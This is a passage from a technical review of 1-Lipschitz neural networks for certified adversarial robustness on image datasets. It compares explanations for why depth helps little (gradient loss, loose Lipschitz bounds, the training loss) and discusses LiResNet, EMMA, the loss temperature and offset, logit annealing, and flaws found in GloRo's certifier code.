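| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.71 (1/√2) | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | −0.62 | 62% |
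| 1 | −1 | 100% |

The layer leaves gradient components along directions with s = 0 unchanged and reverses those with s = ‖W‖ without changing their length. Components with s between these values shrink, and those with s = ‖W‖/√2 become zero. When all units are inactive, the layer is the identity, so the gradient does not shrink. SLL can shrink gradients in the same way.

Meunier and colleagues point out that the convex potential layer is a Householder activation when W has a single row and there is no bias. MaxMin on a pair of values is therefore also a residual block of this kind. Sorting three values is not, because, as *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes, some reorderings of three values have an asymmetric matrix, whereas the Jacobian of a single step down a convex function is always symmetric. Residual blocks of this form can thus preserve the gradient norm, but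 only in special cases.

Meunier and colleagues suspected that their layers shrink distances, which would make their certificates too cautious. The certificate assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1, so if the network's true constant is lower, the certified radius is smaller than it could be. Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, their smallest network and a 10-layer SOC network had nearly the same certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (62.3% and 62.0%), but under a ten-step attack with a radius of 0.8, their network was more than 10 percentage points more accurate. A stronger attack might narrow that gap, so it is only an indication that the certificates are too cautious.

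The linear residual block, x + Conv(x), has no such built-in loss. It is a single linear map, I + C, and training can make its singular values nearly equal, which makes it nearly orthogonal up to a constant factor. GloRo encourages this because it penalizes only the largest singular value, so the smaller ones can rise to the same level without increasing the bound. Starting close to the identity does not by itself prevent gradients from shrinking. If the largest singular value of C is 0.05, those of I + C can range from 0.95 to 1.05. After dividing by the largest, a gradient in the worst direction keeps 90% of its norm per block and 14% after 20 blocks. The orthogonalized version of the block avoids this loss too.

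### Orthogonal networks that stop improving

Shrinking gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because SOC networks are built to preserve gradients, yet their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 20 layers and had fallen sharply by 40. Imperfect orthogonality cannot explain the fall, because Singla and colleagues calculated that approximation errors raise the Lipschitz constant of the finished 40-layer network to no more than 1.0001. A layer with more outputs than inputs always shortens some gradients, but according to Li and colleagues, only the first layer is of this kind in most architectures, so this loss does not grow with depth.

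A control experiment by Li and colleagues shows that preserving the gradient norm does not guarantee high certified accuracy. They froze the orthogonal convolutions at their random starting values, which preserved the gradient norm as well as training them did, and trained only the dense layers. On CIFAR-10, the small network, with two convolutions, reached a certified accuracy of 36.4%, and the large one, with four, reached 27.5%. The extra convolutions helped only when all the layers were trained, which gave 50.0% for the small network and 58.3% for the large one.

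Networks of convex potential layers pose the opposite problem for the explanation. They can lose gradient at every layer, yet their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with each increase in size, from 62.3% to 63.3%, 63.9% and 64.4%. The networks grew from 20 to 120 convolutional layers and also became wider, so the gain cannot be attributed to depth alone, but they showed no sign of the decline that SOC showed by 40 layers. Brau and colleagues, citing a comparison by Prach and colleagues, also report that the residual term in convex potential layers and SLL improves performance.

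Meunier and colleagues trained still deeper networks, with 100 to 1,000 convolutional layers of 30 channels each. All of them trained without batch normalization or limits on the size of the gradient, although the deepest took a few epochs to start improving. The extra depth did not improve clean accuracy, so making a very deep network trainable is evidently not enough to make its depth useful. The researchers note that Lechao Xiao and colleagues had also seen no accuracy gain from extra depth in ordinary convolutional networks with up to 10,000 layers.

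Defenders of the explanation can reply that preserving the gradient norm is necessary but not sufficient, because a gradient of full length may still be hard to follow if the weights have to stay orthogonal. Li and colleagues proved that orthogonal convolutions with 2×2 filters and n channels fall into at least 2(n+1)² separate regions, which is 8,450 for 64 channels. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it cannot jump from the region where it starts to a better one. Doubling the number of channels solves this for the kind of convolution BCOP builds, but quadruples the number of parameters.

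This reply fits the evidence better than the original explanation. It would explain why BCOP, SOC and LOT differ so much at 40 layers even though all three use orthogonal convolutions. It also suggests that better ways of training orthogonal weights should make depth more useful. Brau and colleagues describe one such method, used in LipNeXt. Each update moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices, which removes the need to convert unconstrained weights into orthogonal ones at every step.

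The theorem of Anil and colleagues establishes that gradient preservation is necessary only for functions whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, although *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, presents it as a general condition for expressive networks with constrained weights. The results for convex potential layers suggest that a classifier can do without some of its gradient, provided that each layer loses little enough of it for training to work.

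## Second explanation: loose Lipschitz bounds

The GloRo and LiResNet researchers attribute the weak effect of depth to loose Lipschitz bounds. They think the Lipschitz constant computed for a deep network is higher than the true one, and that the excess grows with every block. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues hypothesize that any looseness in the bounds on single layers compounds, so very deep networks become over-regularized, meaning that training restricts them more than robustness requires.

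If the Lipschitz bound on each block is 1% too high, the bound on 12 blocks is too high by a factor of 1.01¹², or 1.13, and the bound on 36 blocks by a factor of 1.43. The certified radius is proportional to the margin divided by the bound, so the 36-block network loses 30% of its certified radius. GloRo's training penalty also depends on the bound. A loose bound raises the penalty just as a steep network does, so training may flatten a network that is already robust.

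The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be a loose bound even when each constant is exact, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles only horizontal distances and the next doubles only vertical distances, together they stretch no distance by more than a factor of 2, but the product of their constants is 4.

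### How loose the bounds are

Leino and colleagues measured how loose the Lipschitz bounds are in networks trained with GloRo. They used optimization to search the whole input space for the steepest slope. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the steepest slope they found and the computed bound. They also searched within the certified radius around each test image and averaged the results.

| Dataset | Computed bound | Steepest slope found | Average near test images |
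|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the Lipschitz bound with the steepest slope found in the search would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The search may have missed steeper slopes, so using the exact Lipschitz constant could have added at most six percentage points for this network.

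The CIFAR-10 network has six convolutional and two dense layers, so its bound is at most about 4.6% too high per layer. At that rate, the bound on a 36-layer network would be five times the true value. A bound this loose could easily cancel any benefit from depth.

Near a typical CIFAR-10 image, the slope was less than a quarter of the bound. Even so, using a single constant for the whole input space need not limit certification. Leino and colleagues proved that if a network's local constants certify a finite set of images, some other function certifies the same images with one global constant. Their proof gives every point in the input space the label of its nearest image in the set. The function's value is the distance to the boundary where the label changes, so its slope is 1. Certified images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so each lies more than ε from the boundary.

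In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that if the classes are far enough apart, a function can in theory be accurate, robust and certifiable from its Lipschitz constant. Their proof does not show that training can find such a function, or that a program could compute a tight bound on its Lipschitz constant.

### A residual block with a tight bound

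An ordinary residual block outputs x + g(x), where the branch g usually contains two or three convolutions with activations between them. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if some change in the input changes g's output by K times as much in the same direction.

Hu and colleagues consider this unlikely in the LiResNet paper, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Suppose K is 0.1. If the branch turns a change by 90 degrees, the block lengthens it by a factor of √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005, while the bound is 1.1. The bound is about 9% too high for one block, and over 12 blocks it is too high by a factor of about 3.

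The problem is somewhat smaller than the argument implies, because the constant depends on the most stretched direction, not a typical one. If the branch is a large random matrix with a constant of 0.1, the block stretches some direction by a factor of about 1.07. The bound of 1.1 is then a little under 3% too high per block, but that still compounds to almost 40% over 12 blocks.

LiResNet avoids the 1 + K bound by making the branch a single convolution. The skip connection can also be written as a convolution, whose filter has a 1 at its centre for each channel's connection to itself and zeros everywhere else. Adding the two filters gives one convolution that computes x + Conv(x) exactly. For example, a centre weight of 0.05 connecting a channel to itself becomes 1.05. The power method then estimates the largest singular value of the combined convolution, which is the block's true Lipschitz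 constant.

Hu and colleagues actually train the block x + (1/√L)·β·Conv(x), where L is the number of blocks and β holds one learned multiplier per channel. This block is still linear, so it folds into one convolution in the same way. They took the scaling from earlier work on residual networks without normalization. If L branches make unrelated contributions of similar size, their sum grows roughly with √L, so dividing by √L keeps the total change about the same at any depth. The factor 1/√L is 0.29 for 12 blocks and 0.17 for 36.

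A MaxMin activation follows each block, because without it the stack would reduce to a single linear map. A convolution before the backbone turns the image into a 16×16 grid with W channels, and the backbone keeps that size. After the backbone, another convolution and a dense layer produce a vector of 2,048 values, or 4,096 for ImageNet, for the final classification layer.

### The EMMA loss

Hu and colleagues also changed the training loss. GloRo's artificial class depends only on the strongest competing class, so each training step widens only one gap between logits. With many classes, the strongest competitor changes often. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

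Their replacement, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), raises the logits of all rivals at once. For each rival i, it computes the radius at which the true class y is currently certified against that rival:

κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ) / K_yi

Here f_y and fᵢ are the two logits, and K_yi bounds how fast the gap between them can change. EMMA clips κᵢ to [0, ε], multiplies it by K_yi and adds the product to the rival's logit before applying ordinary cross-entropy. The table shows the effect for a rival with a logit of 0.60, with K_yi = √2 and ε = 36/255.

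| True class's logit | κᵢ | Rival's logit in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.07, raised to 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.106 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.21, cut to 0.141 | 0.80 |

If a rival class scores above the true class, EMMA leaves the rival's score unchanged, as in ordinary cross-entropy. Once the true class leads, EMMA raises the rival's score to match it until the lead is large enough for a certificate at ε. Beyond that point, the rival's raised score falls below the true class's and the loss shrinks. The gradient treats the limited radius as fixed but still passes through K_yi, so training can also reduce the loss by lowering the Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues found that adding the full ε·K_yi to every rival from the start regularized the network more strongly and gave worse results.

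EMMA contributed little on CIFAR-10. In a LiResNet with 12 blocks of 256 channels, certified accuracy was 66.3% with EMMA and 66.2% with an earlier GloRo loss that has separate terms for accuracy and robustness. The gain was 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has the most classes of the three datasets.

### Three architectures compared

To test whether the linear block caused the improvement, Hu and colleagues used GloRo and EMMA to train three types of network, all with 256 backbone channels. The ConvNet has one plain convolution per block and no skip connections. The ResNet has ordinary residual blocks, with two convolutions and a MaxMin activation in the branch. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

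| Dataset | Blocks | ConvNet | ResNet | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6 | 38.0 |

Only LiResNet improved with depth. On CIFAR-10, its lead over the ConvNet grew from 1.5 points at 6 blocks to 7.1 at 12. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 79.9% at 6 blocks to 81.0% at 18. The ConvNet's clean accuracy fell from 77.9% at 6 blocks to 72.5% at 12.

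However, loose bounds on single blocks cannot explain why the ConvNet did so badly. Each of its blocks is one convolution, and the power method is as accurate for a plain convolution as for a folded one. The ConvNet can also represent the same functions as a LiResNet of the same size. The two differ mainly in how they parameterize their weights, which affects where training starts and how gradients reach the early layers. The ConvNet's failure to converge at 18 blocks also suggests a training problem.

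The comparison with the ResNet is a better test of looseness, because both networks have skip connections. LiResNet led the ResNet by 5.2 points at 6 blocks and 6.5 at 18. But if looseness had compounded unchecked as blocks were added, the ResNet's accuracy should have fallen, and instead it stayed at about 60%.

Over-regularization could still explain the flat result. A ResNet's bound can stay low if its branches are weak, since 1 + K is close to 1 when K is small. Extra blocks would then do almost nothing, so they would neither help nor hurt. The size of the trained branches would have tested this, but Hu and colleagues do not report it.

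The ResNet and LiResNet also differ in ways other than the tightness of their bounds, and any of these differences could affect training. The ResNet's blocks have twice as many convolutions and an extra activation, and their formula has no 1/√L factor. Their multipliers β start at zero, which Hu and colleagues found worked best for this architecture.

A smaller experiment with transformers gives some further support for the looseness explanation. Transformers alternate attention layers, which mix information between parts of an image, with residual feed-forward blocks. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Hu and colleagues replaced it with a learned mixing of positions that is the same for every image. Making the feed-forward branch linear then raised certified accuracy from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100. Both versions have skip connections,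 so skip connections alone don't explain the gain, but a linear branch may also be easier to train.

### Up to 36 blocks and 512 channels

Hu and colleagues then trained LiResNets with up to 36 blocks, again with 256 channels. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5 | 37.2 | 29.8 |
| 12 | 66.3 | 37.8 | 30.3 |
| 18 | 66.6 | 38.0 | 30.6 |
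| 24 | 66.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |
| 30 | 66.9 | 38.4 | 30.6 |
| 36 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.4 |

They also varied the width, keeping the depth at 12 blocks:

| Dataset | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.6 |

Using six times as many blocks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points, and more than half of that gain came from the first six extra blocks. Accuracy was flat from about 30 blocks. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy peaked at 24 blocks and then fell by 0.3 points. That drop is no larger than the measurement noise, since the two tables give 30.3% and 30.0% for the same configuration. LiResNet gained very little from being deeper, but it avoided the decline seen in SOC, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 7.6 points between 20 and 40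 layers.

The design did give good results with few parameters. A LiResNet with 6 blocks of 128 channels and 5 million parameters reached 64.4% on CIFAR-10, the same as the largest convex potential network, which has 236 million. On ImageNet, a network with 12 blocks of 588 channels and 86 million parameters reached 35.0%. Hu and colleagues believe this was the first deterministic certification result for that dataset. They certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. Several rival designs with orthogonal convolutions did not easily fit into memory at this image size.

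### Tight bounds or easier training

The *Recipe* paper reports diminishing returns beyond a dozen or so blocks, and the researchers added capacity through large dense layers instead of a deeper backbone. They attribute this to loose bounds on single layers, but that explanation fits poorly with their earlier paper, which describes the constants of LiResNet's convolutions as exact. If the power method has converged, the only looseness left in the backbone comes from multiplying the constants of blocks that stretch different directions. Hu and colleagues do not report how large this looseness is.

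The depth results allow a rough estimate of the looseness per block. In the largest convex potential network, doubling the radius from 36/255 to 72/255 lowers certified accuracy from 64.4% to 48.0%, or about 0.16 points for each 1% of radius. With 1% looseness per block, going from 12 to 36 blocks would raise the bound by 27% and lower certified accuracy by about four points. LiResNet gained 0.6 points over that range. Either its looseness is well below 1% per block, or looseness cancels nearly all the benefit of the extra blocks. Measuring the steepest slope at each depth, as Leino and colleagues did for their networks, would help decide between these explanations.

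Orthogonal networks are harder to reconcile with this explanation. They lose almost no gradient, so their slope stays close to the bound and little looseness can build up across layers. Yet both BCOP and SOC got much worse by 40 layers.

SLL layers have a different problem. Hu and colleagues report in a footnote that when they replaced the blocks in their 12-block, 512-channel network with SLL layers, certified accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3% to 30.2% on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the largest SLL network performed well mainly because of its number of parameters. They do not say whether they adjusted the training settings for SLL.

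An SLL layer is 1-Lipschitz by construction, so its certificate does not rely on the 1 + K bound. But SLL layers can shrink gradients, which makes the Lipschitz bound of 1 loose and the certificates too small.

Tightness and ease of training are also hard to separate in LiResNet. A block close to the identity has singular values close to 1, which keeps the product of the blocks' Lipschitz constants close to the network's true constant and passes gradients back almost unchanged. The *LiResNet* paper credits the design with both advantages, but its experiments isolate neither. The ConvNet results show that easier training matters a great deal, while the evidence for compounding looseness is mostly indirect.

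### When the computed constant is too low

A Lipschitz bound that is too high only reduces the number of certified predictions, but one that is too low can produce false certificates. Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if every prediction it certifies is robust. The power method does not guarantee soundness, because it approaches the largest singular value from below. Leino and colleagues accept low estimates during training, but say that the method must run to convergence before certification.

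Small errors of this kind also compound. If the estimate is 0.1% too low for each of 36 blocks, the certified radius is 3.7% too large. By the same rough conversion as above, that would add about 0.6 points of certified accuracy, as much as LiResNet gained between 12 and 36 blocks. There is no sign that this happened, but the constants have to be more accurate than this for such small gains to be meaningful.

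Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. The most serious was in the power method. After each step, the code rescales the vector to length 1, adding 10⁻⁹ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with very small weights, the vector can be shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the extra term leaves the rescaled vector too short and the estimated constant is far too low.

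To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with no protection against attacks. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the product of the constants essentially unchanged. This produced the demonstration model, with a reported certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682.

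Another flaw was in how the code handled ties. When selecting the runner-up class, it excluded every class whose logit equalled the highest one, not just the predicted class. If all logits were equal, no runner-up remained, and the code certified the prediction at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. The third flaw was that rounding could reduce the computed constant to zero when the weights were extremely small.

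Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. It uses Gram iteration, which approaches the largest singular value from above. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares all its singular values. After n steps, the program takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the final matrix's largest singular value. It then takes the 2ⁿ-th root to get an upper bound for the original matrix. For a matrix with 128 equal singular values, the worst case for its size, the first estimate is 11.3 times the true value. After 12 steps, the estimate is 0.06% too high.

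On normally trained networks, the verified program gave almost the same results as GloRo's code. Its certified accuracy was 0.01 percentage points lower on MNIST, 0.03 points lower on Fashion MNIST (a dataset of clothing images), and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10, at 35.95%. The flaws therefore matter mainly when someone manipulates the weights or inputs. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training.

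Their MNIST network, which has eight hidden layers, also gives a check on looseness. The verified program certified 95.74% of its predictions at a radius of 0.3, counting both correct and incorrect ones. The share that attacks failed to change was only 1.72 points higher, so a loose bound left few robust predictions uncertified. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and the radius is small for it.

The verified program handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, so it cannot check LiResNet. Computing the constants of even the small CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours on a laptop. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which uses reduced numerical precision to train with less compute. Its constant is therefore only as reliable as the arithmetic used throughout training.

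## Third explanation: bounded logits and the training loss

Shrinking gradients and loose bounds both do more harm as a network gets deeper, whereas the third explanation concerns the output and applies equally at every depth. The Lipschitz constraint limits how far apart the logits can be, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss, suits networks whose logits can grow without limit. On this view, minimizing cross-entropy is the wrong goal for a 1-Lipschitz network, and extra layers only help the network minimize it.

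### The cap on margins

Take an image x₁ of class A and an image x₂ of class B, at a distance d from each other. Let g be the logit of class A minus the logit of class B. The margin of x₁ is at most g(x₁), because B is only one of the rivals. For the same reason, the margin of x₂ is at most −g(x₂). The two margins therefore add up to at most g(x₁) − g(x₂). In a 1-Lipschitz network, the gap between two logits changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so:

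margin of x₁ + margin of x₂ ≤ √2·d

If the images are 1 apart, their margins cannot both exceed 0.71. Each certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so the two radii can add up to at most d, the distance between the images.

Depth does not appear in this formula, and d depends only on the images. Extra layers can bring the margins closer to the cap but cannot raise the cap.

### Cross-entropy with small margins

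Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Suppose there are ten classes and the true class leads nine tied rivals by 0.20, enough to certify the prediction at radius 36/255. Softmax gives the true class a probability of e^0.20/(e^0.20 + 9), or about 12%. The loss is 2.12, compared with 2.30 for guessing uniformly. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.05 turns the lead of 0.20 into 4 and raises the probability to about 86%.

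The gradient matters more than the loss itself. Its size at the true class's logit is one minus the probability, if the loss is multiplied by the temperature to keep the scale the same:

| Margin | Probability, temperature 1 | Gradient | Probability, temperature 0.05 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 8% | 0.92 | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 12% | 0.88 | 86% | 0.14 |
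| 0.40 | 14% | 0.86 | 99.7% | 0.00 |
| 1.41 | 31% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.00 |

At temperature 1, misclassified and certified images produce loss gradients of almost the same size. Training then roughly maximizes the average margin, and it can reduce the margins of a few difficult images to widen others that are already sufficient for certification. At temperature 0.05, an image's gradient almost disappears once the image is certified, so training concentrates on the images that are not yet certified.

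An ordinary network adjusts this scale by itself, because larger weights have the same effect as a lower temperature. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity as its cross-entropy on a training set goes to zero. When they trained such a network on MNIST, the largest singular value in any layer grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. The Lipschitz constant of a 1-Lipschitz network cannot grow past 1, so its loss never reaches zero.

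Singla and colleagues distrust cross-entropy for almost the opposite reason. They argue that once the loss is small, its gradient stops widening margins even if the network could produce larger ones. In the table, this happens at temperature 0.05 but not at 1, so both criticisms can be right for different logit scales. The scale also depends on the input. Using pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every distance, and therefore the cap, 255 times larger.

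### What a 1-Lipschitz classifier can fit

Béthune and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz constraint itself does not make classifiers inaccurate, contrary to common belief. They note that dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant changes no prediction. They also prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce decision boundaries of any complexity, using the distance to the boundary, as Leino and colleagues did. If there is a gap between the classes, some 1-Lipschitz network classifies every image correctly. This result relies on an approximation theorem that constrains the weights in a different norm from the one used for orthogonal layers, so it does not fully cover the networks that researchers train.

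To test this, they replaced the CIFAR-100 labels with random ones and trained a small network with two orthogonal dense layers of 1,024 units and a normalized output layer. The table shows training accuracy in percent. The second loss, HKR, combines a hinge loss with a term that rewards a larger average margin.

| Loss | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, logits multiplied by 256 | 99.9 | 38.2 | 2.1 |
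| HKR, margin target 36/255 | 99.8 | 91 | 19 |

Test accuracy was 1% because random labels contain no information about how to classify new images. But the experiment shows that a shallow 1-Lipschitz network can fit random labels and certify its predictions on most of the training images. Changing the loss more than doubled the share of training images with a certificate.

### Temperature as a dial

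Béthune and colleagues also trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures. They multiplied the logits by a factor τ, so the temperature is 1/τ. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is accuracy under an attack of radius 36/255.

| Temperature | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 52.5 |
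| 0.25 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 56.8 |
| 0.5 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 39.5 |

The accuracies are low partly because the network is small and was trained without data augmentation, but the best temperature still rises clearly with the radius, from 0.5 at 36/255 to 1 at 72/255 and 2 at 108/255. A very low temperature gives the best clean accuracy but poor certificates, because the loss stops increasing the margins while they are still small. The network trained at temperature 0.125 resisted the attack on far more images than it could certify. Its logits changed more slowly than the constraint allowed, as they also do when gradients shrink, but here the loss is the cause.

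At very high temperatures, cross-entropy becomes linear in the margin, so minimizing it maximizes the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, the function with the largest average margin misclassifies almost half the points.

With a well-chosen loss setting, a network of only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that the loss's default temperature partly explains the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks.

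On Fashion-MNIST, Béthune and colleagues trained one network with a temperature that started at τ = 1 and another with a temperature that started at τ = 4, and both ended at τ = 2. The two networks finished with nearly the same balance of accuracy and robustness, and they made the same prediction for 93.5% of the validation images. Changing τ moved networks along a curve on which higher accuracy meant smaller margins. Widening the networks shifted the whole curve, improving both accuracy and margins. Béthune and colleagues therefore recommend comparing architectures by their curves instead of by single training runs.

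### Adding an offset

A low temperature alone leaves margins thin. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, combine it with an offset that demands a larger margin:

loss = t · cross-entropy(softmax((s − u·y)/t), y)

Here s is the vector of logits, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The offset u lowers the true class's logit during training, so that logit has to lead the others by about u before the loss falls much. The factor t in front keeps the gradient at a similar size whatever the temperature. In this loss, u = √2, the margin for a certified radius of 1, and t = 1/4. The gradient then stays close to 1 until the margin reaches about 0.5, well beyond the 0.20 required for a certificate at radius 36/255.

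Their layer, AOL, rescales the columns of a weight matrix so that its largest singular value is at most 1, and training then makes the matrix almost orthogonal. The largest AOL network had 49.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, compared with 35.5% for the 15-layer SOC network of Singla and colleagues. At 36/255 the lead was one percentage point, 64.0% against 63.0%, and clean accuracy was lower, 71.6% against 76.4%.

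A second experiment suggests that most of the lead at 108/255 came from the loss. Prach and Lampert trained their small network with different offsets, changing the temperature in proportion. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| u | t | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| √2/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
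| √2 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4√2 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16√2 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

With u = √2/4, the AOL network's results are close to those of the SOC network at every radius. Raising u to √2 adds 15 points at 108/255 and lowers clean accuracy by 7 points, but barely changes the result at 36/255. Two papers can therefore report similar accuracy at 36/255 and very different accuracy at 108/255 even if neither architecture is better. The offset in the last row, 16√2, corresponds to a radius of 16, which is far larger than the cap allows, and accuracy falls even at radius 1.

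Prach and Lampert (2023) reused the loss in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* to maximize certified accuracy at radius 36/255, and lowered the offset to 0.40, twice the required margin. Brau and colleagues motivate a hinge loss whose target is exactly the required margin, √2·ε for a 1-Lipschitz network.

### Logit annealing

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, keep the offset and temperature but reduce the pull of images whose margins are already large. With p as the true class's probability after the offset and temperature, their loss is:

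loss = −T·(1 − p)^β·log p

They use T = 0.75, an offset of 2 and β = 5. Their new factor, (1 − p)^β, is adapted from focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight. For an image with only one plausible wrong class, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is about 1.3 at a margin of 0, 0.75 at a margin of 1 and 0.07 at a margin of 2. Without the factor, it would still be 0.5 at a margin of 2.

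Lai and colleagues argue for annealing on the grounds that a 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity, so widening one image's margin uses up capacity that other images need. The radius term of Singla and colleagues pushes equally hard to widen the margin of every correctly classified image, however large that margin already is, and stops abruptly when an image is misclassified. In tests by Lai and colleagues, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they gave that term more weight.

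They support the argument with a theorem based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs attached to the data. The theorem uses a loss that is 1 at a margin of 0 and falls to 0 at a margin of τ (here a target margin, not the factor of Béthune and colleagues). With high probability, the average training loss is at least the error rate on new images, minus twice the complexity, minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The complexity is at most the Lipschitz constant times the average length of an image, divided by τ.

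However, the theorem rules out nothing for realistic numbers. A CIFAR image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so the limit on the complexity is 14 even for τ = 2. The theorem then gives only a negative lower bound on the training loss. The random-label experiment is also evidence against a strict capacity limit at small margins, since a shallow network certified 91% of its training images at 36/255. It certified only 19% at 72/255, so capacity may still matter for larger margins.

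The loss does improve results. Lai and colleagues compared it with plain cross-entropy in a 10-layer LipConvnet built from their BRO layers. These layers are orthogonal and reverse the part of the input that lies in a learned subspace. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
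| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4 | 28.1 | 18.2 | 11.6 |

The new loss raised certified accuracy at every radius while reducing clean accuracy little or not at all, which changing the temperature or offset alone did not do. The gain at 36/255 was smaller when compared with cross-entropy plus the radius term, between 0 and 1.1 points across three layer types and several widths. In a LiResNet on ImageNet, where the baseline already used EMMA, logit annealing added 1.3 points at 36/255 and 1.8 at 108/255.

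It is less clear that annealing causes the gain. On CIFAR-100, varying β from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than a quarter of a percentage point, and β = 1 gave the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Lai and colleagues do not report results for β = 0, which would remove the annealing and leave only the offset and temperature, so the offset and temperature may account for most of the gain.

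### Whether a better loss makes depth useful

If the loss were keeping deep networks from improving, a better loss should help them more than it helps shallow ones. Singla and colleagues trained SOC networks of eight depths with and without the radius term, using the same Householder activation throughout, which allows a direct test. The table shows how many points of certified accuracy the term added on CIFAR-10.

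| Layers | Gain at 36/255 | Gain at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
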